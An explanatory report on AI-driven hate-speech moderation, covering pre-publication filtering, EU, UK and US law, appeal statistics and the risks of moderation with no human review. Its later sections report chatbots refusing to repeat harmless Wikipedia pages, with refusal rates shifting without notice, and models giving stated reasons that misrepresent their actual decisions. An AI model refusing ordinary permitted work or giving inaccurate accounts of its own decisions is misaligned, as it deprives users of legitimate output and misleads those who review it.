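Posts blocked before publication leave no public record for outsiders to check. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *When digital platforms have to limit freedom of expression* calls filters' hidden decisions, which outsiders can't examine, a human rights problem. Ordinary moderation can be audited. Tonneau and colleagues rechecked their sample of tweets five months after the day they studied and found that only about 20% of the hateful ones were gone. Hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than other tweets. If Twitter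 had blocked tweets before publication, they would not have been in the sample, and outsiders could not have counted how many were blocked wrongly.

Someone whose post is blocked will know if the platform tells them, but readers can't object to losing a post they never saw. Roblox's hash marks are a partial exception, since they show other players that the filter has blocked something.

### Is an accurate filter still a form of censorship?

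Lawyers call a measure that stops speech before publication a prior restraint. According to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, the English licensing system, which expired in 1695, required approval from the state or the church to publish anything. American courts still strongly presume that prior restraints by the government are unconstitutional. The free-expression advocate Emma Llansó applied the idea to platforms in a 2020 article whose title is also its conclusion, *No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem*.

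Vargas Penagos explains why legal scholars have considered prior restraints especially dangerous. Speakers have to seek permission or try to get a ban lifted, which delays their speech even if they succeed. And whoever decides has to guess at the effects of speech that hasn't been published yet.

Better accuracy answers part of this objection. If a filter takes a twentieth of a second, authors whose posts pass won't notice the delay. The burden and the delay fall on authors whose posts are blocked, and a more accurate filter wrongly blocks fewer of them. Filtering still requires a guess about a post's effects, but so does automatically deleting the post one second after publication. Even a perfectly accurate filter would enforce bad rules, and every user would still need a company's approval to speak. The company can also change its conditions overnight without readers noticing what is missing.

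A platform can act early without blocking a post, and the case for doing so is good for prompts. A prompt delays a post by a few seconds, and most Twitter users who saw one sent their reply anyway. The case is weaker for holds. A short hold restricts an author less than permanent removal, but delay is one of the harms that worries critics, and a comment on a live debate may be worthless an hour later. Hiding a post restricts its author less than deleting it, but the author can't contest the decision if the platform hides the post secretly. Filters also face legal limits, separate from their technical ones. European courts permit prior restraints only under strict conditions.

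### What unaided prevention would require

To block hate speech before publication without human review, a platform would need a system that passes several tests. The first limit below comes from the earlier arithmetic on rare events. The others are illustrative, and a platform or regulator could set them differently.

| Requirement | A measurable test |
|---|---|
| Far fewer false positives | In a random sample of new posts, the filter catches 90% of hate speech and wrongly blocks no more than one in 3,400 harmless posts |
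| Context without intrusive surveillance | It passes the first test using only the post, the conversation and the author's public posts, without inferring race, religion or sexuality |
| Reliable confidence scores | About 90% of the posts that score 0.9 are hateful, in live traffic and in each language |
| Comparable performance | Recall and the false-positive rate stay within a published margin for every language, dialect, target group and medium |
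| Quick adaptation | Within a day of a new event or coded term, recall on related posts returns to normal without more wrongful blocks |
| Affordable checks | The filter checks every post within the time the service allows, at a price the platform can sustain |

Published evidence falls furthest short on the first test. No model in the Twitter study combined high precision with high recall at any threshold. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), recent LLMs also flag harmless replies partly because the replies address someone as "you". Rewriting the second-person wording in replies deep in a thread cut one model's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Stricter settings reduced false positives but missed nearly all toxic comments. When the researchers flagged only comments rated "very toxic", they flagged 0.9% of all comments and found 6.1% of the toxic ones.

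The model behind Twitter's prompts did better on precision. Annotators agreed that 95% of the English replies it selected were toxic. But that figure doesn't measure how many toxic replies the model missed, or how well it would recognise hate speech rather than rudeness.

The conversation around a post is the obvious context to use first, because the post's author has already chosen to join it. A company could then add one kind of information at a time, such as the author's earlier public posts, and measure how many errors each addition prevents. If information about the author's identity prevents few errors, the company has little reason to collect it. If it prevents many, as Davidson's experiments suggest it might with reclaimed slurs, the company has to choose between accuracy and privacy.

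Reliable scores matter more when no person reviews doubtful posts, because the score alone determines whether the platform publishes, prompts, holds or blocks. The evidence so far is discouraging, since both the cheap model in Yadav's test and the reasoning models in Meta's study were often overconfident. A company can correct scores by comparing them with labelled posts, but it would have to repeat this whenever hate speech became more or less common.

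The trials of early action provide little evidence of whether it would work equally well across languages and media. Twitter's prompts and Nextdoor's second filter covered only English. The Nigerian campaign used a model trained on Nigerian posts, which shows that researchers can build detection for a setting that large companies have neglected. But frequent errors were acceptable in that campaign, because a person the model misjudged only saw an unnecessary advertisement. Errors would matter more in pre-publication blocking, and Tonneau and colleagues found that detection was especially weak in non-European languages. Even fewer tests have covered video.

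Roblox updates its rules within minutes, and an operator can rewrite an LLM's prompt just as quickly, though earlier tests showed that the model's decisions may not follow the new wording. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* explains that, since November 2, 2026, UK guidance has also asked certain services to prepare a written plan for crises, meaning serious threats to public safety linked to a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content. Neither a plan nor a quick update shows that the new decisions are correct. To test that, a platform would need labelled posts from the first hours of an event, when even people may not yet know what a new phrase means. Some users will also look for ways around any filter, so it is likely to be less accurate later than at launch.

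Cost is the easiest requirement to meet, at least for text. Meta might handle 200 billion posts in a quarter, and checking that many with the model in Yadav's test would cost $5 million. A model a thousand times more expensive would raise that to $5 billion. If the cheap model checked every post and passed only 2.5% to the expensive one, as TikTok's router does with videos, the total would be about $130 million. Images and video would cost more, and live chat may not leave enough time for the second check.

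### What better models can't settle

Better models and more computing power could plausibly solve the problems of speed and cost, and fix much of the weak performance in neglected languages. They should also reduce plain misreadings, such as treating "you" as a sign of hostility or a quotation as an attack. Progress has been quick, and most published tests used models that are now out of date.

Some requirements also depend on agreement about the rules. Even trained annotators often disagreed about which tweets in the Twitter study were hateful. A better model could predict the final label more often, but it would be learning how one group settled the disagreement. Disagreement also makes confidence scores ambiguous. A score of 0.9 could mean that 90% of readers would find a post hateful, or that there is a 90% chance an expert would say it breaks the rules. Those two numbers may be far apart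 for a joke that divides its audience.

Americans and Indians often judge the same meme differently, so a company that wants equal accuracy in both countries first has to decide whether to apply one standard or two. Someone also has to decide when the platform should start treating a new coded term as an attack, since a harmless phrase may turn into an insult over several weeks while some people still use it innocently.

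A model also can't determine how many wrongful blocks are acceptable. A filter might have to block one in 1,000 harmless posts to catch 80% of hate speech. At the rate of hate speech found in the Twitter study, it would block about 997 harmless posts and 2,320 hateful ones in every million posts. Members of a group under attack might accept that, while a journalist who often quotes extremists might not.

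People can make all these choices when they write the policy and set the thresholds, without reviewing any individual post. But they often discover what a rule fails to cover by looking at real cases. A platform without reviewers would need another way to find such cases, such as having auditors read a random sample of what the filter blocked.

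## Which decisions does the law reserve for people, and what do appeals show?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a large platform delete a post as hate speech without anyone reading it, but does not let software alone decide the author's complaint. This is the clearest legal limit on moderation without human review. British law is looser, and American law leaves the matter almost entirely to the companies.

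### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for an illegal post it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it does. A user's report counts as knowledge if a careful company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the post is illegal. A call to burn down a named mosque would probably meet that test, but a sarcastic caption under a photograph of a hateful leaflet probably wouldn't.

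Article 7 lets platforms voluntarily search for illegal posts without losing this protection, and Article 8 rules out any general obligation to search. EU law therefore neither requires nor forbids a filter that scans every post for hate speech. The articles that deal directly with automated decisions are mostly about disclosure.

| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its automated decision-making and human review in its terms and conditions |
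| 15 | Report at least once a year on its automated moderation, including indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate |
| 16 | Tell people who report a post if software handled the report |
| 17 | Give the author reasons for a restriction, including whether software found the post or helped make the decision |
| 20 | Let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and involve qualified staff in deciding the complaints |

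Small companies are mostly exempt from Articles 15 and 20.

Article 17 applies when a platform makes a post less visible as well as when it deletes one. A company that hid a comment from other users, as Facebook did in the earlier study of hidden comments, would have to tell the author and explain why, if it had the author's contact details.

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to report an error rate but sets no maximum. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the largest platforms must report every six months, and all companies have had to use common templates since July 2025. A platform can comply by publishing combined figures for all violations, as Facebook did, and still reveal little about hate speech.

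Article 20(6) is the only one of these rules that reserves a moderation decision for people. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform in the EU can therefore remove posts without human review beforehand, but it must involve staff when users appeal. This applies to Meta, even though its March 2026 plan didn't promise human decisions on appeals over individual posts.

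It is less clear how much human involvement the rule requires, because Article 20 sets no minimum time or method for review. A moderator who reads the post, the conversation and the complaint before deciding clearly satisfies it. A supervisor who approves a thousand of a model's recommendations at the end of a shift probably doesn't. The DSA's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, call for human review where a complaint system uses automation, which supports the stricter reading that bulk approval isn't enough.

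The rule also applies only when somebody complains. If users appealed as rarely as they did on YouTube in spring 2020, a platform could lawfully make more than 97% of its removals without human review. People who report a post can complain if the platform leaves it up, but a hateful post that nobody reports never reaches this stage.

EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the DSA as in force, with a correction in March 2026 that doesn't affect the English text.

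### Does data protection law go further?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

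Article 22 probably applies to some moderation decisions and not others. Losing an account that provides someone's income could easily count as a significant effect, while losing one comment about a football match probably wouldn't. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* and later consulted the public on it. Under the draft, as summarised in Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR*, removing content or suspending an account may fall under Article 22. A platform with no human involved in those decisions would then need one of the article's exceptions and have to provide the safeguards.

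The draft also suggests that platforms searching for illegal content on their own initiative should avoid automated decisions with legal effects, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025). If regulators applied that advice broadly, it would restrict removals that the DSA otherwise permits. Mondaq's *Layered approach needed for compliance* reports the board's warning that even a small error rate on a very large platform produces many errors, which can damage reputations or restrict lawful speech.

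Article 22 also generally forbids companies to base these decisions on sensitive data, such as a person's religion or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A system that inferred an author was gay in order to recognise a reclaimed slur could therefore break the law, even if the inference made its decision more accurate.

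The EU may soon reword Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU privacy and data law. Its version of Article 22 replaced the individual's right with a list of cases in which a company may decide by software alone. The digital-rights network EDRi objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

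Member states then scaled back the proposed change to Article 22. An early draft of their position left it out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A May draft, the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), did amend the article, but it again described a right and kept human intervention as a safeguard. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21. Four days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had no position yet and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a final text.

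### Two court rulings on automated filtering

The EU's Court of Justice has considered how far the law can require platforms to filter posts. Its two main rulings on this both depend on whether software can filter them without making a new judgment about each post, though neither ruling concerns hate speech.

*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019) began when a Facebook user shared an article about an Austrian Green politician and called her corrupt and a traitor. Austrian courts found the comment unlawful. The Court of Justice had to decide whether a national court could also order Facebook to remove other posts with the same message, despite the ban on general monitoring.

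The court ruled that a national court can order a platform to remove identical posts, whoever publishes them. The order can also cover posts with equivalent wording if the message is essentially unchanged and the order specifies what to look for, such as the person's name. The differences in wording must be small enough that the platform doesn't have to assess for itself whether a post is unlawful. Within those limits, the platform can use automated search tools.

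Such an order works much like a matching bank. The court treated the order as a specific search, so it didn't conflict with the ban on general monitoring. But even an identical copy can have a different meaning. A journalist might repeat the insult to report on the case, and software that searches for the politician's name and the word "traitor" would find that report too.

LLMs make the boundary harder to draw. The software available in 2019 mostly found words and close variants, but a current model can also recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. A court could describe that as either a better search or the independent assessment that the ruling doesn't allow courts to demand. It looks more like independent assessment the more freely the model interprets the message.

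In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland challenged a copyright rule that makes certain platforms liable for users' uploads unless they make best efforts to block works that rights holders have identified. The court accepted that large platforms could comply only by checking uploads automatically before publication, and that this restricts freedom of expression. But it upheld the rule because the legislation contained safeguards.

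The most important safeguard was that platforms must not block lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies. The court said that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms can't be required to block uploads if they would have to assess the content independently to know whether it is unlawful. The court also relied on users' right to complain and have a person review decisions to remove or block their uploads.

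A law requiring platforms to filter hate speech would face the same objections, probably in a stronger form. Software can look for a protected song because the rights holder can supply a copy, but nobody can supply a copy of every hateful remark. It would be hard to defend a filter as adequate if it mistook quotations and ordinary insults for hate as often as the public models in the Twitter test did, although the court set no numerical standard.

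The ruling limits what lawmakers can demand, so it doesn't directly prohibit a filter that a company chooses to run. Article 14 of the DSA partly covers these voluntary filters by requiring companies to enforce their own rules proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. This requirement matters because 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

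### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to use proportionate systems to remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Its priority offences include stirring up hatred over race, religion or sexual orientation. Platforms should treat a post as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that it is. Under the Act, software, people or both may make that judgment, so the test does not reserve the first decision for a person.

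Platforms must let users complain, including when detection software removes a post in a way the terms of service don't provide for. The Act doesn't expressly require a person to decide the complaint. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows companies to use software alone for most decisions with significant effects, provided the person affected can obtain human intervention. As in the EU, it isn't clear that removing a single post would have a significant enough effect to qualify.

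The UK regulator, Ofcom, can recommend what the Act calls proactive technology, which includes software that looks for illegal content before anyone reports it. Ofcom must first consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is, and it can't use its codes of practice to recommend scanning private messages. In its November 2026 decision, it didn't recommend such software for hate speech. When services use software to match known images of child sexual abuse, Ofcom's code says they should have people check an appropriate proportion of the matches. If Ofcom thinks some human checking is necessary even for images that are illegal in any context, it would be odd to expect less for hate speech.

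### The United States

The First Amendment protects most hate speech in the United States, so the government generally can't order a platform to remove it. Platforms can still choose to remove it, because the amendment restricts the government and not private companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields platforms from many lawsuits over what they remove in good faith, and it doesn't require a person to make the decision.

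Florida and Texas tried to limit that freedom in 2021. Texas barred large platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they express, and both states required platforms to explain individual removals to users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of situations the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform is engaged in expression, much like a newspaper editor, when it selects and removes posts for its main feed under its own rules. Texas couldn't override those choices just to balance the mix of opinions.

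In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined platform owners who use an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model decide what counts as hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice at all. A platform could answer that people chose the model, wrote its policy and tested its decisions. That answer is weaker if models also draft the policy. Barrett's opinion doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that an American company could lose some constitutional protection by removing people from the process.

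### Very short deadlines

In February 2026, India gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or government agency. Such orders can cover posts that threaten public order, which may include attacks on a religious community. For comparison, TikTok took a median of 3.05 hours to act on user reports of illegal hate speech in the EU, so about half of those actions would have missed a three-hour limit.

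A removal order identifies the post, so a platform can comply automatically without judging whether the post is hateful. The short deadline mainly removes the chance for a lawyer or a moderator who knows the language to notice that the order is mistaken. A platform may also start deleting similar posts to avoid further orders.

A 2020 French law would have imposed large fines on platforms that left clearly illegal hate speech up for more than 24 hours after a user reported it, but the country's Constitutional Council struck down that part of the law before it took effect. Platforms would have had to judge many reports quickly without a court's help, and the fines would have given them a reason to delete any reported post, whether or not it was clearly illegal. Faster software would help platforms meet the deadline, but they would still risk more by leaving a post up than by deleting it.

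### What 50 million reversals mean

In the first two years of the DSA, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%, according to the European Commission. The right to complain helped people recover posts and accounts, and without it most of those mistakes would presumably have stood.

It would be wrong to conclude that 30% of moderation decisions are mistaken, or that AI is wrong 30% of the time. People choose whether to appeal, and someone who has lost a harmless post has more reason to do so than someone who knows they broke the rules. If *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, and *b* the same share for correctly removed posts, then the share of appeals that should succeed is:

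e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

The result depends on all three numbers, and *e* can't be calculated from the success rate alone. Suppose two platforms each remove 100,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 5,000 (5%) | 20,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 2,000 (40% of them) | 2,400 (12% of them) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 4,750 (5% of them) | 5,600 (7% of them) |
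| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes as Platform A, but both reverse 30% of the decisions that users appeal. Platform A might have a clearer appeal button, or users who believe that appealing works. In reality, platforms also decide some appeals wrongly, so a reversal rate partly depends on how accurate the appeal decisions are.

As a rough estimate, the 50 million reversals would be about 2% of all decisions. Eight large platforms submitted 630 million records of decisions to the EU's database for the second half of 2025, which would come to about 2.5 billion over two years at the same pace. The true share could be quite different because the database is unreliable and the counts of reversals and decisions don't cover the same companies. Even an accurate share would leave out every mistake that nobody appealed.

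The figures also don't separate automated decisions from those made by reviewers. If 75 of every 100 appeals concern automated decisions and 25 concern reviewers' decisions, an overall reversal rate of 30% could mean that platforms reverse 20% of the automated decisions and 60% of the reviewers' decisions, or 36% and 12%. Appeals against automated decisions would succeed a third as often as appeals against reviewers' decisions in the first case, and three times as often in the second. The Commission's total also covers all kinds of violation and includes penalties against accounts, so the rate for hate speech could be much higher or lower.

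### Appeals outside the platform

A user who loses an internal appeal in the EU can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Platforms must cooperate in good faith, but the body's decisions aren't binding. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

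Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, publishes separate results for hate speech. Its staff judge whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. They don't decide whether a post is illegal. The table shows outcomes from the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) for posts that platforms left up after someone reported them as hate speech. It includes only cases from April 2025 to March 2026 in which staff reviewed the content.

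| Platform | Decisions reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 242 (83%) |
| Instagram | 565 | 418 (74%) |
| Facebook | 385 | 235 (61%) |
| YouTube | 192 | 111 (58%) |
| All four | 1,433 | 1,006 (70%) |

These results come from a sample of disputes, so they can't establish how often platforms fail to enforce their hate speech rules. Davies, in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*, reported them as a sign of systematic failure, which may well exist. Three campaign groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left online. These groups specialise in hate speech, and many organisations that use the service are trying to document failures, so they have little reason to submit reports that the platform rejected correctly. The three groups' success rates ranged from 64% for the Polish group to 84% for the Slovak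 one, so a platform's score partly depends on who sent in the cases.

The 70% can't be an error rate for AI either. A post may stay online because a model gave it a low score, because a reviewer judged it acceptable, or because nobody processed the report. The Centre writes that most of the Slovak disputes involved posts that had escaped automated filtering or that platforms had never assessed. Posts that escaped filtering would be evidence against the software, while those never assessed might be evidence that it should have processed more reports.

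After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, a non-profit organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre had reviewed 20 of the disputes and overturned Meta's decision every time. Meta's rules expressly forbid such comparisons, and recognising one usually takes no knowledge of local politics or the author's identity, so these weren't borderline cases, whether people or software handled the reports.

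There is much less evidence on wrongful removals. The Centre reviewed only 77 removals for hate speech and overturned 35 (45%). In one dispute over a suspended account, it found that a Romanian user's post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision. Campaign groups can collect hundreds of visible posts, but only the author and the platform can see a removed post. The gap between 77 removals and 1,433 posts left online therefore doesn't mean that platforms wrongly leave posts up more often than they wrongly remove them.

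Platforms also influence which cases the Centre can examine. If a post is still online and the platform doesn't send the content, staff can follow the user's link. For a removed post, they depend on the platform, which supplied the content in only about a third of the removal disputes the Centre decided. When content is missing, the Centre can decide for the user by default. These default decisions made up 72% of its total. If they are counted, users won about 88% of all cases, but that figure reflects missing evidence more than bad moderation.

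Winning an appeal often changes little. The Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Decisions took 65 days on average. By then, most of the people who would ever see a hateful comment have probably seen it, so even a successful appeal to have it removed does little to prevent the harm.

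## What are the risks when AI judgment is the only judgment?

If no person hears appeals, a model's decision on a post is final, and nobody reads enough posts to notice when its decisions start to go wrong. Some of the risks would remain even if the model made fewer mistakes than people do, because they depend on who can change its instructions, whether its mistakes keep affecting the same speakers, and whether anyone would find out.

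### The same mistake a million times

Suppose a harmless phrase appears in a million posts, and one reader in ten would misread it as hateful. If 1,000 reviewers divide the posts among themselves and judge each one independently, they will wrongly remove about 100,000. A single model that always classifies the phrase the same way will remove either all of the posts or none. If there is a one-in-ten chance that training produces a model that classifies the phrase as hateful, the expected number of wrongful removals is also 100,000.

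The difference is large for someone who uses the phrase often. If a platform disables an account after five removals, a person who writes the phrase in ten posts has about a one-in-600 chance of losing the account when reviewers judge the posts and a one-in-ten chance when the model does. The true gap is narrower because real reviewers share some mistakes by following the same guidelines, and LLMs sometimes give different verdicts on the same borderline post.

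Chance affects what a model learns. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained toxicity classifiers several times with different random seeds, which are numbers that set a model's starting values and have nothing to do with any rule about speech. The models were about equally accurate on average, but the verdict on around 30% of the test texts depended on the seed. The share was higher for texts about LGBTQ topics than for texts that annotators had tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. Verdicts also varied on some texts on which human annotators were unanimous.

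Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides a case by flipping a coin. A user can't detect this arbitrariness by testing the model, because the platform never runs the versions that would have decided differently. The classifiers in the experiment are small and old by current standards, and test collections contain far more difficult texts than ordinary traffic does, so 30% is much too high an estimate for live posts. A platform can reduce the effect by training several copies and taking a majority vote, but this doesn't remove mistakes that all the copies share.

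Whether a post stays up can also depend on which AI supplier the platform happens to use. In Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs, performance varied widely between systems, and whether a system was built for moderation did little to predict how well it would do. The same friendly use of a slur could therefore stay up on one platform and be removed from another with identical rules.

### Would a consistent machine be fairer?

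The best reply is that moderation should be consistent. Two people who post the same joke should get the same decision, but under human review the decision can depend on which contractor is on shift and how tired they are. Meta makes a version of this argument when it writes that AI helps it apply human judgment "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". Keydar and colleagues describe a similar argument in legal theory, where supporters of fixed rules say that rules treat like cases alike, while discretion leaves room for personal sympathy and political agendas.

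A machine's bias is also easier to measure and correct than a contractor's, as the tests with paired messages showed. A platform can rerun a million old decisions overnight to check for bias.

This helps only with errors that somebody looks for. Nearly every appeal over the Colombian cartoon succeeded, but Meta's matching software kept deleting it because nobody was watching for the pattern.

Keydar and colleagues point out that consistently applying one rule to different cases can produce unjust results, as when a platform treats a slur the same way whether a friend or an attacker uses it. They also doubt that LLMs apply rules in the ordinary sense. Facebook's published hate speech policy grew more specific over the years, becoming more like a rule that sets a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. An LLM's decisions, they argue, depend instead on a vast number of tiny distinctions between contexts,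 which they call "rules by the millions". Nobody wrote those distinctions down, so a user who has read the policy may still be unable to predict what the model will remove.

### Verdicts that change without notice

What a user has learned about a model's limits can become outdated when the company updates the model. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to detect such changes. It asked chatbots to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social and political topics, recorded which pages they refused to repeat, and ran the whole test again every two weeks. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone made chatbots unlikely to refuse a page for its style.

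Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2% of pages for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but refusal rates for some topics changed abruptly. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't rise. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20% of them, and OpenAI hadn't announced either change.

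These percentages come from very few pages. The jump to 20% on abortion came from two pages, and the rise on Israel, which had about ten pages, probably reflects about four more refusals. Dai and colleagues therefore reran some requests 100 times each on GPT-4.1, which had also begun to refuse more pages about abortion. The model never repeated the main page on abortion as asked, and it always repeated an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused a page about anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, although it had accepted that page in the regular tests. The increase for abortion therefore looks real, but a single request can be misleading when the model sometimes accepts a page and sometimes refuses it.

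The cause is unknown. Texas was passing a law against distributing abortion medication that week, and the war in Gaza was in the news, but Dai and colleagues call any link to company policy speculation. The study measured whether a chatbot would repeat a text, rather than whether a platform would delete a post. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which scores text for hate, violence and other violations, is the tool in the study most like a platform's classifier. Its results stayed constant between public updates.

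A platform can guard against unexpected changes in a model's verdicts by keeping one fixed version, or by running an open-weight model itself, and switching only after testing the replacement. The test has to compare individual verdicts as well as average accuracy. If the old and new versions each misjudge 500 of 10,000 posts, both are 95% accurate, but they could disagree about as many as 1,000 posts. Policies written by people change too, but when Meta changed its policies in January 2025, it published the change and people could argue about it.

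### Plausible reasons that explain little

When a platform removes a post, the stated reason is often all the author has to respond to. If the post was actually removed for a different reason, the author may dispute the wrong point on appeal. A human reviewing the appeal can at least compare the stated reason with the post.

Several studies have found that AI explanations of moderation decisions can sound better than they are. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) asked LLMs why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic. The models mostly gave stock phrases about safety and seldom identified what in the comment had triggered the flag. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated explanations of hate speech decisions in English, French and Greek. When the system had misclassified a text, its explanation could still read smoothly, but it tended to include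 irrelevant details that supported the verdict. Annotators also noted that explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was.

The chatbots in the Wikipedia study also gave doubtful reasons. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs in China, giving its length as one reason, but the researchers counted more than 380 cases in which it had repeated a longer page. Length was the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals.

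There is a good case on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that an honest explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They had a model answer a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

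gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation, and A₁ is the accuracy with it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

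So explanations carry information about how a model decides. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A moderation model could cite a slur as its reason for removing a post and then leave up the same slur against another group. Mayne and colleagues didn't test moderation, and in most of their tasks the misleading explanations had little to do with race or sex.

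Their method would suit a platform. If a model's explanation for removing a post cites one word, software can delete that word and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. The post's author can't run that test if only the company can query the model. Meta's new AI support assistant is meant to make it easier for users to see why a post was removed. If the assistant writes its own explanation of another model's decision, the experiment gives some reason to expect that explanation to be less informative than one from the model that made the decision.

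### Changing what people may say by editing a sentence

Before LLMs, a company that wanted to change what its systems removed had to involve policy staff, annotators and engineers, some of whom could object to the change or leak it. With an LLM, one person can edit the prompt to tell the model to treat criticism of a country's government as an attack on its people, and the model may start doing so within minutes. Palla and colleagues warn that prompt edits are hard to track and that it can be unclear who is responsible for the resulting decisions.

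Governments already try to influence what models generate. China requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the US government would buy only LLMs it considers truthful and ideologically neutral. In the Wikipedia study, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. A platform that moderates with someone else's model could adopt such restrictions without choosing them.

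This evidence is indirect because it concerns chatbots and doesn't document an owner or a government secretly rewriting a platform's moderation prompt. A high refusal rate doesn't prove political control either, since OpenAI's moderation endpoint also flagged the Chinese topics more than any others, usually because the pages described violence.

Owners could also impose their views on human moderators, and a spoken instruction to a team leader may leave no record. A prompt is text, so a company can log and publish every version and show which decisions each edit changed. Automated moderation could be more open than human moderation in that respect, but the company controls the log. Neumann and colleagues argue that technical tests of a prompt can't guarantee good governance, and that the people a platform governs also need meaningful disclosure and a way to hold the company to account.

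### When the language changes overnight

In a war or a riot, new insults and code words spread within hours, and moderation mistakes can do more harm than usual. A post the AI misses may help people organise an attack, and one it wrongly removes may be a warning or the only footage of a crime.

A monitoring system can overlook the problem because hate speech is a small part of all traffic. A model that used to catch 90% of hate speech would catch only 45% if half of the hateful posts switched to a code word it didn't know. At the rate found in the Twitter study, only about 0.15% of all posts would use the new word, so a tool that tracks the platform's general language would detect almost no change.

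*DriftGuard* (2026) proposes software to detect this. It monitors changes in the overall text, changes among posts that resemble known harmful ones, and signs that the model is missing more harmful posts. In tests on posts from later periods and other sources, the last two monitors detected shifts that the first missed. Updating the model with selected difficult examples then helped it catch more toxic posts. Someone still has to establish what a new phrase means before the model can learn it correctly.

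There is little direct evidence on how LLM moderators perform in a crisis, but older systems give reason to worry. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) cite documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which said that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, presumably meaning that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were harmless. They also cite a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much evidence of serious crimes disappears through such removals. Both examples predate current models and concern extremism rather than hate speech.

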